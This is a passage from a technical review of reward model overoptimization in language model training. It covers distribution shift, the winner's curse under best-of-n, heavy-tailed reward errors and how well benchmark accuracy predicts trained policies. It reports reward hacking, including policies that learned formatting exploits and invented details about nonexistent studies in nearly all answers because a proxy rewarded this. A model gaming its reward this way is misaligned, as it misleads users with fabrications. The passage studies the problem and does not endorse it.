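| Nine Tulu models, data matching the PPO prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two Tulu models, other preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three Llama Instruct models | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama reward models had the best benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among the starting policy's responses, yet training with them produced the worst policies. One spoiled reward model, which scored only 42.0 on the benchmark, also brought the policy to 56.4. The mismatched runs were still at a disadvantage when Malik and colleagues repeated them with a weaker KL penalty.

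Distribution shift would explain this pattern well. The Llama models did well in best-of-16, where all the responses come from the starting policy, and fell behind only when training could change the policy. But Malik and colleagues did not measure how accurately each reward model ranked the later responses. They also report scores from the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline in the policy. The reward models may also have differed in the size of their score margins, which affects PPO but not best-of-16.

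The training data cannot be the whole explanation. One of the Llama models learned from the same preference data as several Tulu models, including responses from the starting policy. With the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, two Tulu models brought the policy to 59.5 and 60.3, while the Llama model brought it to 56.4. The reward models differed in the network each was trained from, which affects how a reward model scores responses unlike any in its data. Neither the KL divergence nor the coverage measures described earlier reflect this effect.

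A possible mechanism is that reward models favour text from their own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked its own base models' responses somewhat higher than the other families did. A Tulu reward model may therefore keep a Tulu policy near its usual style, much as a KL penalty does, while a Llama reward model may pull the policy towards a style it cannot imitate well. Malik and colleagues did not test this link. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model.

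### Which changes in the responses matter most

A response can differ from the training data in ways that optimization would never produce. Several offshoots of *RewardBench* test particular changes, such as length and style, or translation into other languages. *reWordBench* (2025) tests typos, paraphrases, and other changes that should not affect the correct ranking, and leading reward models were substantially less accurate on it. In *reWordBench*, training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut this drop in accuracy by about half on one set of difficult chat questions. The training also made the reward model more robust to other kinds of change and led to better policies, with win rates of up to 59% against a policy trained in the standard way.

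Typos make the reward model less reliable, but training won't push a policy to add them unless they raise its score. Length, format and tone are more dangerous because they often do raise it. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if most of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, training may increase the weight on detail and politeness even on prompts where they are irrelevant. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats wordiness, flattery and tone as examples of one problem. Its proposed correction improved accuracy on several unfamiliar preference datasets, which supports the view that such shortcuts cause some of the loss of accuracy under distribution shift.

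Reward models are also less accurate on unusually good responses, as Bai and colleagues found with their chat assistant. But choosing the worse of two excellent responses tends to do little harm, whereas a reward model that rewards padding can make every response worse.

The experiments measure lost accuracy, while the harm in a training run also depends on whether optimization pushes the policy towards the change. Taking both into account gives a rough ranking, from most to least harmful in an ordinary run:

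| Change | Effect on the reward model | Does optimization push the policy there? |
|---|---|---|
| More length, formatting or flattery | Overrates the responses | Yes, because they raise the score |
| New wording or another model's style | Loses about 7–9 points of accuracy after translation or paraphrasing | Yes, if the score favours that style |
| Unusually high quality | Loses accuracy, partly because the pairs are closer | Yes, but mistakes cost little |
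| Typos and random errors | Loses accuracy | Rarely |
| New prompts of a familiar kind | Loses about 2 points after translation | No, because developers choose the prompts |

This ranking is a judgment, because no experiment has compared all five in the same training run. It excludes a complete change of task because developers can avoid that by choosing suitable prompts. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, however, a change of task did the most damage to explicit reward models. Those trained on maths did no better than guessing on chat and code.

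### When new prompts still matter

Most runs use a fixed set of prompts, so any mismatch between those prompts and the preference data does not grow during training. Prompt shift alone therefore poorly explains a proxy–gold gap that opens late. It can still make the gap open sooner, because larger reward model errors give the policy more to exploit.

New prompts also bring new responses. A person who asks in French usually gets an answer in French, so the row of LeVine and colleagues' table with both prompts and responses translated is more realistic than the one with only the prompts translated. Prompts and responses also both differed for the two Tulu reward models in Malik and colleagues' study that were trained on other preference data. Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker policies, at 57.0 and 58.5, to the mismatch in prompts, but the matching data also included responses from the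 starting policy and was larger, with 270,000 pairs instead of 80,000. Reward models trained on both datasets together did as well as those trained on the matching data alone.

A policy may also receive prompts after training that were not in its training data. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using a small GPT-4o model as the judge to check its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 questions from a separate medical benchmark. The training judge's score on these questions rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

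Yang and colleagues describe the damage as largest on unfamiliar prompts, but only the training judge scored the familiar ones, so those have no gold scores for comparison. The policy's learned behavior clearly carried over to questions outside its training set. That is a different problem from a reward model misjudging new prompts, since the judge received a rubric written for each question.

Prompt shift can grow during training mainly in long conversations, because the policy's own earlier replies become part of the prompt. By the tenth turn, the prompt may include nine of them. This kind of shift accounted for a significant part of the discrepancy that Bai and colleagues found between their reward model's scores and people's choices.

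## Can overoptimization occur when the policy's distribution does not shift?

Selecting on an imperfect score favours the responses it overrates, so a proxy–gold gap can open even if the reward model stays as accurate as it was on its training data. Whether this counts as happening "without distribution shift" depends on which of three things the phrase means:

1. Nobody changes the policy's weights, and the system only selects among its outputs, as in best-of-n.
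2. The policy changes, but its outputs stay among the kinds of response that labellers compared many times.
3. The policy changes freely, and developers refit the reward model at every step to labels on the current policy's responses.

### Three ways to hold the distribution still

Best-of-n draws candidates from a fixed distribution, but the responses it returns have a different distribution. The KL divergence between returned and ordinary responses is at most about 4.5 nats for $n=256$, but the change in scores is large. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Pairwise accuracy averages over all the candidates, most of which best-of-n discards.

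A small KL divergence offers little protection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that if the reward model's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, selection can change the average error by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. That limit is 31% of the range for two candidates and the whole range for 20.

The reward model can make large errors even if the policy stays where data are plentiful, because the labellers may share a mistake or the model may be misspecified. Wahi gives an exact example with five possible outputs. The worst one has a true reward of 0 and makes up half of the starting policy's outputs, but the proxy scores it highest. Average true reward therefore drops from 0.31 with one sample to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four. With a second proxy, which overrates two rare outputs, true reward climbs to 0.68 with eight samples, then falls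 towards 0.10 as more are drawn.

In theory, refitting the reward model gives the best protection. If, after each update, the new score equals the average gold reward of the responses that receive it, then the covariance between score and gold reward equals the variance of the score. Variance cannot be negative, so a small enough update never lowers gold reward. In the straight-line example, once the responses spread evenly around the peak, the best-fitting slope is zero, and a refitted reward model would stop pushing the policy. In practice, each refit uses a limited number of labels and introduces new errors, and some gap remains even after repeated relabelling.

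### Why the winning score is too high

The effect of selection is easiest to calculate for best-of-n. In the earlier example, gold reward $q$ has a spread of 1 across the responses to a prompt, and the reward model adds an independent normal error $e$ with a spread of 0.75. The score $r=q+e$ therefore has a spread of $\sqrt{1+0.75^2}=1.25$. If $M_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning score is on average $1.25\,M_n$ above the mean score. $M_n$ grows slowly with $n$. It is 2.51 for $n=100$ and never exceeds $\sqrt{2\log n}$, a classical result cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

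How good is the winner? For normal variables, the average quality of the responses with a given score is a fixed fraction of that score:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,r=0.64\,r.$$

The gold gain is therefore 64% of the proxy gain for every $n$, and the other 36% is error.

| Candidates | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
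| 10 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.13 | 2.01 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 1.46 |

The results in this table do not depend on the reward model getting worse. Neither the reward model nor the policy changes, and the reward model's accuracy on two random candidates is 79.5% throughout. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

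*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. It also shows that the curse can occur with only one candidate. For example, suppose a change makes a system one point worse, and the test is right on average but has normal noise with a standard deviation of one point. If the system keeps such changes only when they test as improvements, the test overrates the kept changes by 1.53 points on average.

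Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In the normal example, the ideal KL-penalised policy with $\beta=0.5$ gains 3.1 points of proxy reward and 2.0 points of gold reward, almost exactly the same as best-of-100.

A gap of this kind may do no harm. Multiplying every score by 0.64 would make the score equal to the expected quality and close the gap for every $n$, but best-of-n would still return exactly the same responses. The errors reduce the quality gained from best-of-100 to 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. Gold reward never falls in this example, but it rises more and more slowly as candidates are added.

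### What makes gold reward fall

For gold reward to fall, the error has to grow faster than the score. In the normal example, responses that score one point higher are on average 0.36 points more overrated, so they are still 0.64 points better. If they were more than one point more overrated, they would be worse. Gui and colleagues express this with a curve $Q(u)$, the average gold reward of the responses at quantile $u$ of the score. The average gold reward under best-of-n is

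$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates on roughly the top $1/n$ of scores, so $V$ can fall only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. A large $n$ reveals a decrease near the very top.

A rare error in the reward model is enough to cause overoptimization. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds ten points to its score and nothing to its quality. The phrase lowers pairwise accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. With 100 candidates, the phrase seldom appears, and the gold gain is 1.8 points, slightly below the 2.0 without it. With 1,000 candidates, at least one contains the phrase 63% of the time, and the gain drops to 1.1. The gain is lowest, at about 0.7, near $n=2{,}500$. By $n=10{,}000$, about ten candidates contain the phrase. It raises all their scores equally, so the choice among them depends on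 their quality, and the gain recovers to 1.2.

This curve, which rises, falls and rises again, contradicts a theorem in the paper by Khalaf and colleagues. The theorem states that under best-of-n any bounded true reward has at most one turning point. Capping quality at six spreads from the average would make the example bounded without changing these figures. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with $n$. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, in which $V$ has no more turning points than $Q$. The familiar single peak therefore appears when quality rises with score up to some level and then falls.

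Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. For tasks with right answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out which one to expect. Going from one candidate to two helps if correct answers outscore incorrect ones more than half the time. With very many candidates, all that matters is whether correct or incorrect answers produce the more extreme scores. For normally distributed scores, the group with the larger spread eventually wins, even if its average is lower. If correct answers have the higher mean $\mu_c$ and incorrect ones the larger spread $\sigma_w$, the two groups' highest scores draw level at about $n^\star$ candidates, where

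$$\log n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a spread of 1. If incorrect answers have a spread of 1.25, $n^\star$ is about 3,000, but if their spread is 1.5, it is about 7. A correct answer outscores an incorrect one about equally often in both cases, 73% and 71% of the time. The formula is crude for small $n$ and does not give the best number of candidates, but it shows that pairwise accuracy is a poor predictor of when the decline will start.

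### Heavy tails and uneven errors

The most severe failures come from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of quality and quality has much lighter tails, responses above a very high score are on average no better than ordinary ones. Nearly all of them score that high because of a very large error. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, such as normally distributed errors, a response needs some real quality to reach a very high score, so average quality keeps rising with the score.

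Heavy-tailed reward errors also make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose, as Kwa and colleagues do in an example, that the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. A policy that takes 1% of its responses from those overrated by more than 1,000 points raises its average proxy score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Taking 0.1% from those overrated by more than 10,000 points gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. In both cases, the proxy score rises far more than the gold score, because the policy has barely changed and its responses are hardly better.

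For gold rewards with an upper limit, Gui and colleagues work out where best-of-n ends up:

| Error in the score | Gold reward of the winner as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | Can rise at first, but returns to the average of ordinary responses |
| Normal, with the largest spread on bad responses | Can end below the average of ordinary responses |

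The case in the last row requires no heavy tails, only errors whose size depends on quality. In one of their simulations of this kind, gold reward fell although the reward model's rank accuracy was 82.8%, higher than in the harmless normal example. Kwa and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but adds normal noise with a spread of 2 to the scores of mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But only mediocre responses can reach the most extreme scores, so strong optimization ends with mediocre responses.

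The scores that real reward models give seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model of the same size, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the best string they found in 1% of its responses would move about 13 nats from the original policy and gain only about 0.02 points. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score does not prove that the error is light-tailed. They conclude that the declines seen in earlier experiments probably occurred because error and quality were not independent.

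Declines under best-of-n occur in practice, but not often with good reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. They also had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. None of the four reward models showed a reliable decline when given both the question and the answer, but one did when given only the answers. With that model, the share of selected answers that were correct peaked at $n=4$ and was six points lower at $n=256$. Replacing the missing question with a placeholder removed the clear decline, so the cause was probably the unfamiliar input format. That is also a distribution shift, though not one caused by the policy.

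Small reward models trained on noisy labels perform worse. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters and used them to choose among up to 12,600 responses per prompt from a fixed policy. In some runs with 25% of the labels reversed, gold reward rose and then fell. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered gold reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

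### Options that labellers rarely compared

Errors can also be large within the training distribution, on responses that labellers hardly ever saw. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) demonstrates this with a bandit, a simple problem in which the policy chooses among a few fixed options. Option A has a true reward of 1, and options B and C have a true reward of 0. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once.

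A wins its only comparison with C 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. In the other 27% of cases, the only data on C is a label showing that it beat A, the best option. Reward models usually learn by maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Scoring C five points above A gives that label a probability of 0.993, and ten points gives it 0.99995, so training raises C's score without limit. A policy that maximises the score then always chooses C and earns no true reward.

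The reward model here is correctly specified, since it has a separate number for each option, and it ranks A and B in the right order. Comparisons between those two make up 99.9% of the data, so the model would score very well on a held-out test. Collecting a larger dataset does not help if C becomes rarer in proportion. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-option problem in which this failure has a probability of at least 9%. They get this figure by multiplying the 37% chance that the dataset contains exactly one comparison with C by the 27% chance that C wins it. The failure becomes more likely with more options. If labellers compared each of ten useless options with A once, at least one would end up ranked above A 96% of the time.

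Reward models for language are less prone to this because they share parameters between responses and often train for only one or two passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues show that after a single training step from equal scores, an option's score depends on its wins minus its losses. A has about 460 more wins than losses and C has at most one more, so A still has the highest score. Their remedy preserves this advantage during longer training by gradually replacing the labels with the reward model's own predictions, which keeps the scores of rarely compared options near their starting value.

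They also tested the remedy on language models, using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. Policies trained against ordinary proxies became overoptimized within a few thousand steps, but gold reward kept growing when the proxies were trained on the same labels with the new method. They collected no labels on the changed policy's responses, so part of the decline in gold reward must have come from how the ordinary proxies fitted the old data. However, the policy's responses did shift in these runs, and the better-fitted proxies may also have been more accurate on unfamiliar responses.

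### The same reward models under selection and training

Using the same reward models for best-of-n and reinforcement learning would most closely test whether overoptimization requires a changing policy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026) did this with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The study trained each proxy reward model on responses from all three starting policies, labeled using the average of two larger gold reward models. It adjusted the amount of training data so that the proxies it compared had nearly the same pairwise accuracy, about 80%.

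For best-of-n, each starting policy wrote 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama proxies for 600 steps, with three runs per combination. They measured the share of the proxy gain that gold reward did not back, with each reward in units of its own standard deviation:

$$\text{unbacked share}=1-\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\text{proxy gain}}.$$

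The share is 0 if the whole gain is real, 1 if gold reward has not changed, and above 1 if gold reward has fallen.

Under best-of-n, gold reward did not rise and then fall up to $n=256$, but some of the proxy gain was always unbacked, meaning that gold reward did not increase to match it. At $n=64$, the average unbacked share of the proxy gain was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for proxies trained on 80,000. Selection alone roughly accounts for these gaps. If scores are normally distributed, the unbacked share in these units is one minus the correlation between proxy and gold reward. The proxies used for reinforcement learning had a correlation of about 0.71 with gold reward, which predicts a share of 0.29, and the measured shares at 4 nats were 0.24 to 0.37. The match is approximate because the correlation can also reflect differences between prompts, which do not affect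 best-of-n.

| Policy and proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning had the smaller unbacked share in three of the four combinations. The larger shares came later in training. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the share rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost all the later proxy gain was unbacked. Gold reward mostly stalled rather than fell, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In the normal example, the share is the same at every level of optimization, so selection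 on well-behaved errors cannot explain this rise.

Some of the exploits appeared only under reinforcement learning. The researchers removed one feature at a time from the responses and rescored them to measure how much of the unbacked gain disappeared. For the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, removing formatting eliminated 35% of the unbacked gain at step 600. The figure was −20% at step 100, because formatting then raised gold reward more than it raised the proxy score. Under best-of-n, formatting accounted for none of the unbacked gain. Best-of-n can choose only among layouts that the starting policy already produces, so this result is consistent with the formatting exploit requiring a shift in the policy's distribution.

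Another exploit was available before training began. The researchers asked the policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. On the starting policies' own answers, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest admissions of uncertainty, while the gold reward models scored them 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below. After training against this proxy, the policies invented details in 97–100% of their answers, up from 83% for the Qwen starting policy and 95% for the Llama one. The proxy did not have to become less accurate for this to happen, because training only made an existing error more common.

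Training amplifies an existing error only if the error raises the proxy score. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both proxies gave agreeing and disagreeing responses about the same score, although the gold reward for agreeing was much lower. Training barely changed the policies' tendency to agree.

The comparison cannot show how much of the late growth in the unbacked share comes from unfamiliar responses, because reinforcement learning also optimized much harder than best-of-n. By step 600 the Qwen policies had moved 112 to 119 nats from their starting points and the Llama policies 179 to 261, while best-of-256 reaches only 4.5. Best-of-n would need about $10^{49}$ candidates per prompt to reach 112 nats. The late growth could come from new errors on new kinds of response, or from stronger selection on errors that existed from the start, like the one about invented details. Pairwise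 accuracy on the later responses would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers scored each policy's answers to 500 prompts with all the reward models every ten steps, but they do not report how often the proxies and the gold reward ranked those answers the same way.

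## Does higher accuracy on policy samples lead to a better trained policy?

If lost accuracy causes overoptimization, a reward model that ranks a policy's responses more accurately should produce a better policy. Researchers test this by measuring the accuracy of several reward models, optimizing the same policy against each, and checking whether the more accurate ones produced better policies. Nearly all of these researchers measure accuracy before training, so they test whether initial accuracy predicts the outcome. Such a comparison would not reveal a loss of accuracy that affected every reward model equally.

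### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold standard

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold reward. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, optimized with best-of-n or with PPO without a KL penalty. The outcome measure is the share of the achievable gain that the proxy delivered:

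$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is average gold reward, $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized against the gold reward with the same settings. The paper uses this share to measure "policy regret", although higher values are better.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO, accounting for about 57% and 41% of the variation. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak. "Moderate" seems fairer, but the relation is still too loose for choosing a reward model. They also averaged the reciprocal rank of the policy trained with the most accurate proxy. The average for PPO was 0.52, close to the 0.50 it would have been if that policy had always come second.

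Pairs of proxy and gold reward models with similar accuracy could also produce different outcomes, whereas under the normal-error model described earlier, each accuracy would correspond to a single outcome. Gold reward hardly fell under best-of-n when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but it fell with nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels reversed.

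Expected calibration error (ECE) barely predicted the outcome, with a rank correlation of 0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO. This is not very surprising, because neither method had a KL penalty that inflated reward margins could outweigh.

### Whose responses should the test contain?

Wen and colleagues then replaced the test responses with responses from one model at a time. The table gives rank correlations between accuracy on each test set and the outcome.

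| Test responses written by | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the starting policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| The original RewardBench mixture | 0.75 | 0.61 |

In best-of-n, the reward model scores only the starting policy's responses, yet accuracy on those responses was the worst predictor of performance. For PPO, it was the best predictor, but the difference between it and accuracy on the original mixture was smaller than the reported uncertainty.

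The quality of the test responses mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by gold reward and took the better and worse response of each test pair from different parts of the ranking. Best-of-n results correlated most with accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response, while PPO results correlated most with accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response. They suggest that PPO optimizes harder and so moves the policy towards highly ranked responses, where agreement with the gold reward matters most.

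This counts against a simple version of the shift explanation, in which a reward model fails because it has to score responses from an unfamiliar model. If that were the cause, testing the reward model on the policy's own responses should predict the trained policy's quality much better. But the experiment is a limited test because the policy's responses were sampled before training, so they had not shifted. Reversing labels at random also makes a reward model less accurate on every model's responses, so the ten proxies would probably rank in a similar order whichever model generated the test responses. The result on quality fits a narrower version of the explanation, in which training moves the policy towards unusually good responses that the reward model cannot tell apart.

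Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs for 14 public reward models on maths problems. They measured overoptimization by choosing among up to 1,024 responses per problem and fitting one curve to the gold reward, $f$, and another to the proxy reward, $g$, as the distance $x$ from the starting policy grew:

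$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ the test score explained for six of the designs. Correct answers were the gold standard, and the policy was a maths model. In the designs with several responses, the reward model passed only if it scored every correct response above every incorrect one.

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Variation explained |
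|---|---|---|
| One solution written by a person | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 18% |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 21% |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 94% |
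| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for maths. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4o's rewritten versions averaged 407, while the solutions from GPT-4 without RLHF were wordy. A reward model could therefore pass or fail that test on length alone. Including varied mistakes made the test much more informative, even though none of them had to come from the policy.

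$\gamma$ is measured entirely on the starting policy's responses, yet it explained more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO. That leaves less than 30% for other factors, such as how accurately the reward models scored later responses. However, the 14 models probably differed widely in their ability to judge maths, and the result might be different for a more closely matched group.

The design that best predicted $\gamma$ was not the best for predicting PPO results. One design explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results, while another that tracked $\gamma$ more closely explained 74%. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also suggest that requiring every correct answer to beat every incorrect one suits best-of-n, while PPO depends more on a stable training signal. The difference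 could also be due to chance, since the comparison used only 14 reward models.

Matching the test prompts to the training prompts may matter more than matching the model that writes the responses. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, replacing or paraphrasing more of the prompts steadily weakened the correlation between accuracy and PPO results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the policy's training prompts predicted the policy's improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with that improvement.

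### Why an accurate reward model can make training slow

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows why this matters for policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. Take a simplified policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible response. Ignoring the KL penalty, the derivative of the average score with respect to the logit of response $y$ is

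$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r_x\big),$$

where $\bar r_x$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. If all the likely responses score close to this average, every derivative is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The main theorem states that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the gold reward, is at least proportional to

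$$\big(\text{reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Suppose one reward model gives a policy's three likely responses scores of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Both rank the responses correctly, but the second model's scores have a variance 10,000 times smaller, so the theorem's minimum time is about 22 times longer. Rescaling all scores to a fixed range won't help if the scores of responses the policy almost never writes already span that range. GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores within each group, which would enlarge both the small differences and any noise in them.

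A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one scores a single excellent response far above everything else and ranks the rest wrongly, so the policy soon learns to write that response. The proof assumes the simplified policy above and exact gradients. The result does not apply to best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

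The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose responses A and B are both excellent, but each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B will learn quickly from the reward model that favours A and get almost no signal from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A. The researchers trained several small language models against four public reward models and found that the best choice varied with the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest rise in its own score but not in gold reward, so high variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model's scores match gold reward.

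These theorems concern training speed, and slow training is a different failure from overoptimization. A reward model with low variance leaves the policy close to where it started, whereas an inaccurate one can make the policy worse.

### On-policy against off-policy accuracy

The same paper has the most direct comparison of accuracy on the policy's own responses with accuracy on other models' responses. The researchers trained five reward models on pairs of responses labeled by a gold reward model, ArmoRM. They varied the share of pairs that came from the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and took the rest from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores compressed, so that it ranked responses the same way but gave them nearly equal scores.

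| Pairs from the starting policy | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by gold gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

(The paper plots the gains and gives their rank correlations with the other columns. Only one order fits all of those correlations, and the last column shows it.)

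Across all six rewards, gold gain had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward variance, 0.20 with on-policy accuracy and −0.54 with off-policy accuracy. The compressed gold reward, which was built to be accurate but slow, has a large effect on these figures and makes accuracy look less useful. Among the five ordinary reward models, the correlation is 0.60 for on-policy accuracy and −0.30 for off-policy accuracy. The reward model that had never seen the policy's responses had the best off-policy accuracy of the five and gave the worst result. This supports the shift explanation better than Wen and colleagues' test does, because the reward models here had learned from different responses.

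However, the experiment used only five reward models, and ranking them by reward variance gives the same order as ranking them by on-policy accuracy, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

They may be two parts of one quantity. As explained earlier, a small step towards higher scores raises gold reward in proportion to the covariance of score and gold reward among the responses to a prompt. A covariance is a product:

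$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,q)=\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_q.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is closely tied to on-policy accuracy, and $\sigma_r$ is the square root of the reward variance. The spread of gold reward, $\sigma_q$, is the same for all six reward models. If scores are roughly normal, $\rho\,\sigma_r$ is about 0.38 for the reward model trained only on the policy's responses, 0.33 for the compressed gold reward and 0.15 for the reward model trained on none of the policy's responses. So a reward model with 66% accuracy can improve a policy faster than one with perfect accuracy. The estimate is rough, because it predicts that the compressed gold reward would come third, but it came fifth.

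These results cover only the first epoch. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the full gold reward, and it could fall. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy tended to cause this.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Accuracy predicts results best when the reward model scores only the starting policy's responses, as in best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results. Their PPO results hardly varied among reward models scoring from about 50 to 69. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three reward models that performed about equally well under best-of-n, but two of them quickly led to worse policies under PPO.

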